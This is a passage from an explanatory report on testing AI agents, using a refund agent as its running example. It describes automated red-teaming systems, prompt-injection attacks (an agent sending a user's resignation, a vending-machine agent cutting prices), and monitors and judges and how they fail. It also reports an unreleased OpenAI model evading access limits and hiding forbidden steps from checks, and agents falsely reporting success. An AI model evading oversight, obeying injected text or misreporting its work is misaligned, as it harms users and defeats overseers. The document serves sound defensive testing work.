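every check the agent makes before retrying gives the same empty result as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore sends it again, and both requests take effect. Waiting longer helps only if the operator knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited up to an hour before checking prevented the duplicate and completed the task in 84 per cent of runs, which took 50 simulated minutes on average.

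The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. The service acts on each label only once and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li added key support to every tool that needed it, duplicates from late requests fell from 61 to 9 per cent in a group of four models, and duplicates from double delivery fell from 74 to 7 per cent. The remaining late-request duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. The shop can avoid this by having its own software attach the key.

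Idempotency keys prevent a second refund, but they don't show whether the first went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the software around an agent by replaying recorded model responses. When a reply was lost or late, software without safeguards repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while software with all the safeguards never did. Xu then kept the keys but switched off the step that checks the outside service after a failure. There were still no duplicates, but in every trial that produced a result, the software could not establish whether the action had happened. The trials reuse a small number of cases, so they are better evidence of how these failures happen than of how often.

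The shop can test its monitors the same way. If it simulates 100 double refunds and a monitor flags 80 in time to stop the second payment, the monitor's recall for this fault is 80 per cent. A fixed rule against refunding more than the price of an order should catch nearly all of them.

### Success once and success every time

If an agent succeeds on one attempt with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds on all of $k$ attempts is

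$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time therefore has a $0.9^8$, or about 43 per cent, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request many times a day, so the shop should care about this figure at least as much as the 90 per cent success rate.

The calculation assumes that the agent is equally reliable on every task. Suppose it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its average success rate is still 90 per cent for one attempt, and it is also 90 per cent for eight successes in a row. Developers can find and fix the one bad task quite easily. If an agent fails every task one time in ten, its faults are harder to find, because a single run of each task will miss most of them. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two agents.

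Some studies use a much easier standard, success on at least one of $k$ attempts. With $p = 0.9$ and eight attempts, the chance of meeting it is almost 100 per cent. This standard suits work where someone can pick the best result, such as drafting code, but it doesn't suit the shop's refunds, because each one takes effect when it is issued. Even by this standard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 44 per cent of Lia and Dipta's tasks in four attempts with all the disturbances present, against 92.5 per cent on a single undisturbed attempt.

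The drop under faults compares the success rate with faults, $p_f$, to the rate without them, $p_0$. A tester can report it in percentage points or as a share of the original successes:

$$\text{absolute drop} = p_0 - p_f, \qquad \text{relative drop} = 1 - \frac{p_f}{p_0}.$$

A drop in success rate can be measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate, and the choice can change the conclusion. In Lia and Dipta's results, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 90.8 to 72.5 per cent, and that of a smaller model, Qwen3.5 122B, fell from 33.1 to 14.2 per cent. Both lost between 18 and 19 points, but GPT-6 Astra lost about a fifth of its successes, while the Qwen model lost more than half.

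### Faults that spread between agents

If the shop uses one agent to read refund requests, another to decide them and a third to pay them, a fault in one can reach the others. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes three disturbances for teams of agents: stopping an agent mid-task, corrupting its prompts, and corrupting its output before the next agent reads it. The shop could change £60 to £600 in the first agent's message and record whether either of the other agents checks the amount against the order. The share of runs that end in a £600 refund measures how easily the error spreads. In the other runs, the point where the process stops shows which agent caught the error.

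*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents can reinforce one another's errors, and that agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input. Suppose the deciding and paying agents each catch 80 per cent of wrong sums. If their misses are independent, 4 per cent of errors get past both, but this rises to 20 per cent if they share a model and miss exactly the same cases. The shop has to test the agents together, because testing each one alone would give 80 per cent in both cases.

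Planted errors can spread, as they did in Shi and colleagues' simulated teams. Accidental errors may spread less easily, since nobody has worded them to persuade. But agents often pass on false reports even without an attacker. Most agents in Li's tests duplicated a payment and reported success, and such a report gives a supervising agent no reason to look further.

Finding where a fault began is a separate task for monitors. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests this by injecting faults into the models, tools, safeguards and connections of five agent systems, then removing every trace of the injection from the telemetry. A monitor has to name the type of fault and the component where it occurred. An operator who knows which agent is at fault can pause it and leave the others working.

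### When to test again, and what stops a release

A test result describes the agent as it was that day. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a new model version, an edited prompt or updated reference documents can change a product's behaviour without any change to its code. Testing becomes continuous when such events start a new run automatically. The shop might use a scheme like this:

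| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every task, with and without faults |
| Edited prompt | The core tasks, and those the edit concerns |
| New tool or changed format | Every fault on that tool, and its combinations with payments |
| Wider permission | Tasks in which the agent should not use it |
| Every night | The core tasks, in case a provider has changed something without notice |

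The core tasks should include ordinary refunds, refunds the agent ought to refuse, and the double-refund test with its twin. Operators should run the full set on a new model because a good score on undisturbed tasks is a poor predictor of performance on disturbed ones. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 92.4 per cent of Lia and Dipta's undisturbed tasks, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 90.8 per cent. With all the disturbances present, Gemini passed 27.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra passed 72.5 per cent. An operator who switched to Gemini based on the undisturbed scores could have made the agent much less reliable.

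The operator also needs a release gate, a rule about which results stop the new version from going live. For severe and irreversible errors, one failure should be enough. If the agent refunds twice in any run of the double-refund test, the release stops until somebody has found the cause. The test needs enough runs to catch errors that happen only occasionally. An agent that refunds twice in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 independent runs, but less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 60.

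Applying the same rule to every minor error would be unworkable. If each of 200 tests passes 99 per cent of the time, at least one will fail in 87 per cent of releases. Developers may then rerun failed tests until they pass, which hides intermittent faults, because an agent that refunds twice one time in ten will pass nine reruns out of ten. It is better to count every run and limit how far the overall pass rate can fall.

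Small drops take many runs to detect. A tester needs about 700 independent runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. At the 2.6 minutes per run in Iannillo and colleagues' study, 700 runs would take about 30 hours one after another, or three hours on ten machines. Giving both versions the same tasks and faults reduces the number of runs needed, because differences between tasks cancel out.

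Developers who see the same tests every week may adjust the prompt until those tests pass. The operator can limit this by hiding some tasks from them and regularly replacing a share of the tasks. The operator should also write down the gate, and who may overrule it, before the results arrive. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide during a test whether suspicious activity was a reason to stop, and they let it continue. A team with a release due the next morning would face similar pressure to explain away a single double refund.

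## Automated adversarial testing after release

Operators can test a deployed agent with a second language model that bases each new test on how the agent responded to the last one. This imitates a real attacker, who looks for the agent's weak points and changes approach when an attempt fails. A fault injector, by contrast, causes only the problems its designer had in mind. Because the tests keep changing, developers can't tune the agent to a familiar list, and testing can continue for as long as the agent is in use.

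### One round of the loop

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a system from Microsoft Research that divides the work between three roles. The challenger writes a test, the target is the model or agent under test, and the judge decides whether the target failed. For the refund agent, one round would go like this:

1. The software looks up how many tests it has run on each kind of risk, and how many the agent failed.
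2. It picks a risk, such as a refund to the wrong card, and a general approach to testing it.
3. It may also pick a known test case as a starting point.
4. The challenger writes a new test and describes what a safe agent would do.
5. The agent works on the task with imitation tools, which record every call and never touch a real system.
6. The judge reads the agent's reply and tool calls, gives a verdict and a severity, and suggests a follow-up.
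7. The software saves the full record, and the next round starts from the updated counts.

The choice in step 2 has to balance known weaknesses against risks that have had few tests. After one first test of each risk, CART mostly uses a method called Thompson sampling. If the agent has failed $f$ of $n$ tests on a risk, the software draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(f+1,\; n-f+1),$$

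which represents the failure rates that are plausible given those results. It does this for every risk and tests the one with the highest draw.

Suppose the refund agent has failed six of 20 tests on wrong cards, none of 20 on leaked addresses, and neither of two on vouchers. The average draws are 32, 5 and 25 per cent respectively. The voucher draw exceeds 32 per cent about one time in three, so vouchers will soon get more tests. The draw for leaked addresses exceeds 32 per cent only about one time in 3,000.

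An adaptive search can also get stuck repeating one successful test with small changes. To prevent this, CART shows the challenger short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores, and requires the next test to differ from them.

### What adapting adds to a fixed list

A fixed list of tests can include the right risk but miss the wording or setting in which the agent fails. In one CART run of 99 rounds, the first 12 rounds tested each risk once and found no failures. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the 87 tests from then on went to the two weakest areas.

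Zhang and colleagues compared CART with a plain replay of its known test cases. CART found a higher failure rate in every model for which they had both results. The gap was largest for agents with tools, where the replay found almost no failures. But CART both rewrites the tests and learns from the results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning. The researchers suggest comparing CART with randomly expanded test sets in future work.

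*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of learning. An attacking model had three attempts at rewriting each test that an agent had at first refused. When the attempts were independent, 34.2 per cent of these tests led an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to behave unsafely. The figure was 37.8 per cent when the attacker could see its earlier attempts, and 45.6 per cent when it could also see what the agent had done in response. Full feedback added 6.5 percentage points for an agent running GPT-5 and 18.2 for one running o4-mini. Learning from results clearly helps, but independent rewriting accounted for most of the successes.

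Fixed lists of tests are better for comparing two versions of an agent because both versions face the same tests. An adaptive search runs different tests each time, so one version may look worse only because the search happened to find a weakness earlier. Operators can combine the two methods by adding each confirmed failure from the adaptive search to the fixed list.

### From risks to tests, and a smaller attacker

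SIRAJ needs only a description of the agent's tools and the ability to run the agent. It starts with a broad risk category, such as loss of property, and prompts a language model for six specific outcomes that the tools could cause. For the refund agent, one might be a refund to a card that wasn't used for the purchase. The model then writes five tests for each outcome. SIRAJ shows it the earlier tests for that outcome, and each new test must involve a different sequence of tool calls or a different source of danger. In one test the customer might request a refund to the wrong card, and in another the request might come from text the agent reads.

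Zhou and colleagues built 16 agents from 123 tools and used SIRAJ to produce 30 tests for each agent in each of four risk categories, or 1,920 tests in total. Each group of 30 contained 28.4 different tool sequences on average, compared with 15.6 when the 30 tests were requested directly, without the outcomes or the earlier tests. An existing fixed benchmark had 5.8, but it contained far fewer tests. When the researchers cut SIRAJ's collection to the same size, its figure fell to 6.6, so most of its advantage over the benchmark came from the number of tests. The sequences are also predictions of what the agent will do, and in successful attacks on one set of agents, the agent carried out the whole predicted sequence 63.5 per cent of the time.

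Large models make good attackers but are expensive to run thousands of times. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to do the work of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The large model first attacked 200 practice agents, and the researchers kept 1,950 successful attempts. The small model learned to imitate these, including a short summary of the reasoning behind each one. It then practised by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward was

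$$R = R_{\text{success}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{faithful}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{structure}}.$$

The second term rewards the attacker for keeping the original risk, intent and tool sequence. Without it, the attacker could replace a hard test with an easier one. But this term adds at most 0.4 to the reward, while a success adds 1. Abandoning the original test would therefore still increase the attacker's expected reward if it raised the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points.

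The researchers evaluated the attackers on 384 of the 1,920 tests. The table gives the share of initially refused tests in which an attacker caused unsafe behaviour within three attempts:

| Model running the agent | Small attacker, untrained | Small attacker, trained | Large attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 25.9% | 49.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | 25.5% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| o4-mini | 36.8% | 64.3% | 55.8% |

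When instructed to reason in the same structured way, the large attacker did about as well as the trained small one. The small attacker wrote about a third as much text per test as the large attacker in the table.

Training also raised the success rate by 18.7 points on agents whose tools were all absent from the training data, and by more than 20 points on the other groups. The small attacker still did worse than the large one on agents with entirely new tools, so a company with unusual in-house tools might do better with a large attacker.

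The trained attacker caused unsafe behaviour in 74.7 per cent of all tests on GPT-5-mini, including those the agent never refused. The reported figures imply that about half of the tests had already succeeded in their plain form, so the attacks added roughly 25 percentage points. The researchers set the agents' models to their lowest reasoning effort to save money, which may have made them easier to attack.

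### One bad page among real search results

Some agents can cause harm without anyone attacking them, because they rely on a bad source. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that answer questions by searching the web. It simulates misleading pages, because planting them on the real web could harm the public. For each test, one model writes a harmless question, a description of a harmful outcome and a checklist for judging the result. A second model writes one unreliable page, and the software adds it to five genuine search results.

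The researchers kept a test only if an agent running Qwen3-8B caused the harm when the page was present but not when it was absent. This removes tests that cannot work, but it also raises the failure rates, because one agent has already failed every test that remains. The final set has 300 tests, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, hidden instructions, harmful output, biased content and disguised advertising.

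They tested 17 models, mostly in September 2025:

| How the agent searches | GPT-4.1-mini | Average across models |
|---|---|---|
| One search, using the user's own words | 90.5% | 63.1% |
| Up to three searches, if the agent wants them | 77.8% | 49.3% |
| Several rounds of planned research (fewer models tested) | 57.4% | 38.9% |

Results differed more between models than between search methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only 4.6 per cent of tests when it could choose its own searches. Results also varied by type of risk. In the planned-research set-up, GPT-4.1-mini followed hidden instructions in 9.4 per cent of the relevant tests but repeated misinformation in 77.2 per cent. Testing an agent only with hidden instructions could therefore miss its most common failure.

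The planned-research agent did better mainly because it searched more. When the researchers forced GPT-4.1-mini to make nine searches, its failure rate was 36.7 per cent with ordinary search and 46.2 per cent with planned research. But the simulation adds the bad page only to the first search's results, so later searches return only genuine pages. On the real web, a later search might return another bad page, so the benefit of extra searching is probably smaller.

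All these rates apply only when a bad page is present, so they do not measure how often agents mislead real users. In a separate sample of 8,933 top-ranked search results, Dong and colleagues found that 4.3 per cent came from content farms or similarly poor sites. Most such pages are probably less misleading than one written for a test.

The same tests can measure how well a safeguard works. Warning the agent about unreliable pages helped little. A filter that used GPT-4.1-mini to remove suspicious pages cut failures roughly in half, with a recall of 44.2 per cent.

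### The same target, from 8 to 77 per cent

CART's developers also tested how much a failure rate depends on the models doing the testing. They ran every combination of seven challengers and seven judges on one target, Kimi K2.6, which answered in text and did not use tools. Its failure rate ranged from 8.1 per cent, with Gemini as challenger and Claude as judge, to 77.0 per cent, with GPT-5.5 as challenger and Gemini as judge. Replaying the known cases without a challenger gave rates between 0 and 5.5 per cent.

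The choice of challenger explained 73.9 per cent of the variation, and the choice of judge 5.6 per cent. The rest came from particular pairings and possibly from chance, because the researchers ran each combination only once. An operator who upgrades the challenger may therefore see the failure rate rise sharply even though the agent has not changed. To compare two versions of an agent, the operator should use the same challenger, judge and number of attempts for both.

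The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63 per cent chance within 100. SIRAJ's success rate against GPT-5 also kept rising after the three rounds used in training.

CART used 1,000 rounds in each of its main experiments with text and 3,200 in those with agents. Each round needs at least three model calls, so 3,200 rounds need at least 9,600. The rounds in a search have to run in order because each depends on the last. At a minute per round, 3,200 rounds would take more than two days. A shop could save the long search for major changes, such as a new model.

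### When the judge is wrong

A judge's false positives matter most when real failures are rare. In SIRAJ, the judge (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 records. If it mislabels 6 per cent of failures and 6 per cent of non-failures, it will still measure a true failure rate of 50 per cent correctly, because the errors cancel. But it will measure a true rate of 1 per cent as 6.9 per cent, and only about one in seven of the failures it reports will be real. Such a judge can show that an agent fails often, but it can't measure rare failures.

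Repeated attempts make false alarms more common. SIRAJ stops retrying a test once the judge reports a successful attack. With a 6 per cent false positive rate and independent errors, an agent that never failed would appear to fail 17 per cent of tests within three attempts and 46 per cent within ten. A judge's mistakes can also misdirect an adaptive search. If CART's judge wrongly marks one kind of harmless answer as a failure, CART will run more tests of that kind. If the judge misses a real failure, the search is more likely to move on.

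Dong and colleagues report that people agreed with their judge more than 95 per cent of the time, helped by the checklist for each test. CART's judge got a larger check, in which six other models reviewed 282 of its verdicts and agreed with the pass-or-fail decision in 98.9 per cent of 1,692 reviews. However, the reviewers were all language models, which may miss the same errors. The verdicts also came from Kimi, while the main experiments used Gemini as the judge. The check therefore doesn't explain why the failure rate was 77.0 per cent with Gemini as the judge and 27.7 per cent with Claude, when the challenger was the same. The two searches ran different tests, so either the tests or the judges could be responsible.

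The shop can avoid much of this problem because a payment record shows whether money went to the wrong card. CART similarly plants a marker that shows whether the agent followed hidden instructions. For harms that leave no such trace, people can read every reported failure and a sample of the reported passes.

### OpenAI and Google attack their own agents

Zhang and colleagues propose running CART continuously, connecting it to release gates and using its findings as training data, but they did not test whether any of this makes a released agent safer. OpenAI has gone further with prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's programme for testing the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read a user's email and act on websites. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, tests attacks on a simulated copy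 of the agent and revises them after seeing the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to users, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

In one attack the programme found, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the newly discovered attack class and released it to all Atlas users. It published no success rates before or after the update. It also didn't say how long the fix took, so readers can't tell how long users were exposed after the discovery.

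OpenAI trained a later attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for each valid attack, and the defenders for resisting attacks while still finishing their task. In the announcement, *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) calls this the largest documented safety training run. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts by GPT-Red or the human testers.

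GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that attacks found in simulation can work on a live agent, though it is only one case.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack, found by an early version of GPT-Red, worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, the new model failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded only 0.05 per cent of the time. Even at that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39 per cent chance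 of at least one success.

Google runs a similar programme for Workspace, its office software. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated systems, outside researchers and public reports. A model generates variants of each attack. Google uses some to improve its defences and others to compare results with and without each defence. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates.

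### Whether a fix covers more than the cases found

OpenAI measured its 0.05 per cent figure in test environments that it kept out of training, but it used the same attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. A different attacker may do much better. In the tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hostile text succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03 per cent of the time when the model had full access and no reviewer. The two figures are not directly comparable, because those tests used different tasks and planted the text in web pages and other material, and Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI. The gap is still large enough that an operator shouldn't treat 0.05 per cent as the risk from attackers in general.

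Google's use of separate variants has a related weakness. If variants of one attack appear in both the training and the test data, a defence can score well by recognising that attack. Zavrak's detector similarly scored higher when the same tasks appeared in both sets. Testing on whole classes of attack that were kept out of training would be harder and more useful.

Attackers also adapt to the defences they encounter. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks were more successful against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

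Suppose the challenger finds that text in a courier's delivery note can make the refund agent pay the wrong card. If the shop stops the agent from reading delivery notes, the original attack fails, but the same text might still work in a product review or a customer's message. To find out, the shop should run a new search on the repaired agent with at least as many attempts as before, and preferably a second search with a different attacking model. It should also check that ordinary refunds still go through, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every attack test. A rule in the payment system that sends refunds only to the card that paid would block this harm wherever the hostile text appeared.

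## Testing on real traffic: shadow running, replay and tests built from incidents

Real customers quote old order numbers, complain about two orders at once and change their minds halfway through, but simulated customers do these things only if a tester or a language model thought of them. Operators can test on real traffic in three ways: shadow running, which blocks the agent's side effects; staged release, which sends a small share of customers to a new version; and replay of recorded sessions.

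### Shadow running and the first blocked write

Suppose the online shop wants to try a new version of its refund agent. The current version keeps serving customers, while the new one receives a copy of every message and can look up orders and read the policy. When the new version calls the payment service, software between the agent and its tools logs the call but doesn't forward it. Staff can then compare the two versions' decisions. Zhou recommends this arrangement for high-risk uses because staff can measure accuracy before anyone acts on the output.

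Some reads also have side effects. A web request can carry a customer's address to an outside site, and opening a single-use link uses it up, so the shop has to block these calls too.

The log is reliable only until the new version tries to change something. In the headphones case, the new version requests a £60 refund, and the blocking software returns a made-up success message. If the new version is careful, it then checks the payment record. If the current version hasn't paid yet, the new one finds no refund and may request it again, in which case the log shows a double refund that would not have happened in real use. If the current version has already paid, the new one finds that refund and mistakes it for its own, even if its own request was for the wrong amount.

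The customer's messages also stop fitting the conversation once the new version responds differently from the current one. If the current version pays the customer immediately but the new one asks for a photograph, the customer's next message will be a thank-you with no photograph attached.

The shop can partly fix this by keeping blocked writes in a private copy of the payment record and including them in what the new version reads later. That makes the agent's check work, but it can't supply the missing photograph. The shop should mark the first blocked write in each session and treat everything after it as simulation. A refund agent usually pays near the end, so most of its decisions come before the mark. A coding agent that edits a file at its third step would need its own copy of the project to get much further.

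Monitors are easier to test this way, because a monitor that only reads doesn't change the session. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports such a test on a live agent system. On the first day, a rule against repeated boilerplate text flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. The rule had raised no false alarms in four offline tests, but this false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the problem the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent of days, and the result gives no evidence about recall.

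### Giving a new version a few customers

In a staged release, often called a canary release, the new version first serves perhaps 5 per cent of customers, and its share grows if nothing goes wrong. The software should assign customers at random, because if the new version served only night-time customers, a difference in refunds might come from the customers rather than the agent.

The shop compares the two versions over the same days and decides beforehand what will end the trial. It might use these rules:

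| Measure | When to withdraw the new version |
|---|---|
| Refund above the order's price, or to the wrong card | After one case |
| Refunds that staff later correct | If the rate is clearly higher than the current version's |
| Average refund and share of requests granted | If either differs clearly, up or down, without a good explanation |
| Complaints and hand-overs to staff | If either rises clearly |
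| Tool calls, time and cost per session | If a rise exceeds an agreed limit |

Common problems show up fairly soon. If the new version handles 5 per cent of 1,000 daily refund conversations, it gets 50 a day. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90 to 85 per cent would then take about a week, or 340 sessions with the new version. That many are enough because the current version provides a much larger comparison group.

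Rare harm takes longer. If the new version refunds twice in one session out of 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen even once. That is 60 days at this share. The benefit of a small share is that late detection costs less. If $s$ is the new version's share, $N$ the number of sessions a day, $r$ the rate of harmful sessions and $D$ the detection delay in days, the expected number of harmful sessions before anyone notices is

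$$H = s\,N\,r\,D.$$

If staff learn of the double refunds from customer complaints after two weeks, a full release produces 14 and a 5 per cent release produces an average of 0.7. The smaller release loses this advantage if staff need to see a certain number of cases before they recognise the problem, because the detection time $D$ then grows as the share of traffic $s$ shrinks.

Withdrawing the new version doesn't undo the actions it has already taken, and the old version may read notes that the new one left in shared memory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to training by trial and error, places staged release after simulation, replay and shadow running. It reserves full release for systems whose operators have tested monitoring and rollback.

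### What a replay has to restore

Replay can test a new version on a session that has already gone wrong. To restart the refund agent at its fourth step, the shop has to restore the customer's messages, the agent's instructions and tools, the model version and its settings, the login state, and the order and payment records as they stood at that moment. It also has to restore the clock, because the policy allows refunds for 30 days. An agent replaying the session a month later using the current date would rightly refuse a refund that was valid when the customer asked.

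Rerunning the recorded commands to restore this state is dangerous because it could, for example, issue a refund twice. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that logs every model call and tool call with its result, and returns the agent to an earlier step by loading saved files and recorded results instead of running the commands again. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for office work, describes software that also computes short codes, called fingerprints, from the restored state and rejects the replay if they differ from the originals.

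Even with everything restored, the agent may act differently on replay. Models usually choose their words partly at random. Hosted models' output varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove that randomness, because rounding errors depend on how the provider's hardware groups requests. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones and doesn't claim exact reproduction. The provider may also have changed the model since the recording. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for agents, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

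Once the agent takes an action that differs from the recorded session, the recorded tool results may no longer apply. For example, it might request a delivery photograph that nobody requested in the original session. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for such calls. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the software returns a recorded result only if the request matches the recorded one and comes at the same point in the session.

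An operator can avoid the model's randomness by replaying its recorded decisions, but the replay may still differ from the original run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed sessions from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 replays matched the original printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

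Most of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings were minor. In 25, the printed text about expiring login tokens differed, and 24 of those ended with matching databases and test results. But a live agent would have read the altered text and might have acted on it. The other four had matching printed output and test results, but their databases contained different text messages and password-reset codes, which an operator who compared only the visible output would have missed.

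One session passed all three checks under both methods, but the checks missed a difference between its two replays. One replay had received the same login token every time, and the other had received new ones. When the researchers logged out with the latest token and then used the first, they could create a playlist in one replay but not in the other. This is a single case in an old version of AppWorld, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

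### Replaying traffic with an unreleased model

Replay can also preview a new model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer OpenAI model write the next response. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these responses to forecast the rate after release, then compared the forecast with the actual rate.

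OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while claiming to search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the live system.

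The forecasts were also not clearly better than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer to the actual rate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts matter most when rates are about to change, and they were closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

An unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Without these resources, a judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs. With them, it did so in 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from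 guessing, though a stronger judge might still find differences.

Each of these replays covers one response to one message, and OpenAI doesn't expect them to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case that combined limited release, tests built from failures, and replay. Some OpenAI staff had access to an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes it got around limits on its access or hid a forbidden step from an automated check. Each step could look acceptable even when the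 full sequence led to an outcome the user would not have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour.

OpenAI noticed the problem because it had limited and monitored the model's use. It paused access and built new adversarial tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. It added a trajectory monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

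To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The account is unusually frank, but it gives no number of replays, catch rate or false alarm rate, and it reports no outside check. Press coverage such as NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* relies on the same post. The number of replays matters because a small set supports only a rough estimate. If the monitor had caught 18 of 20 misaligned actions, for example, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 70 and 97 per cent. OpenAI also notes that, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, the model might not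 repeat the same misaligned action in a replay. Some replays may therefore have been easier or harder than the original incidents.

The severity of the misses is also hard to assess from outside. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. A grader could reasonably rate this miss as more severe when judging the possible harm than when judging the result. The false alarm rate also matters for safety, since users who see many needless pauses may start resuming sessions without checking them. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

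The weeks without a serious problem are weak evidence, because OpenAI could have missed one. The company published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked agents from its security tests to the break-in at Hugging Face nine days earlier.

### Turning an incident into a lasting test

Suppose the shop's agent has refunded a customer £240 for headphones that cost £60. She had also ordered a tablet, and the agent used the tablet's price by mistake. The shop has a full record of the session and wants to make sure no later version of the agent repeats the mistake.

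Testers first cut the session down to the parts that cause the failure. They remove one part at a time and rerun the rest several times, because the agent may fail only sometimes. If it overpays in eight of 20 runs without the small talk about the courier, but in none of 20 without the tablet order, the tablet order is very probably part of the cause and the small talk isn't needed to trigger the failure.

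They then write a check for the correct outcome, which here is one £60 refund in the payment record. A check that required the original sequence of steps would fail an agent that reached the right result another way.

Next they vary the details, for example by changing the products and prices, adding a third order, or having the customer describe the item without naming it. In one variant the tablet should be the broken item, so that £240 is the correct refund. Otherwise an agent that always refunds the cheaper item would pass every test.

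Finally, they hold some variants back from the developers and use them only to decide whether to approve a release. As with attack tests, these should include a whole kind of case the developers haven't seen, such as an exchange involving two orders.

The shop can also test the safeguards around the agent, which it needs to do, by keeping the model's bad decision fixed. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, built tests from six recorded failures, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. Their software replays the model's recorded decision and runs the payment tool with new code. In all six cases, the test failed when the tool had no safeguard, and passed with the safeguard or after a harmless edit. A test that replayed every step from the record could not detect whether the safeguard was missing, because the payment tool never ran. The agents used simulated models, so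 the study shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would reproduce real incidents.

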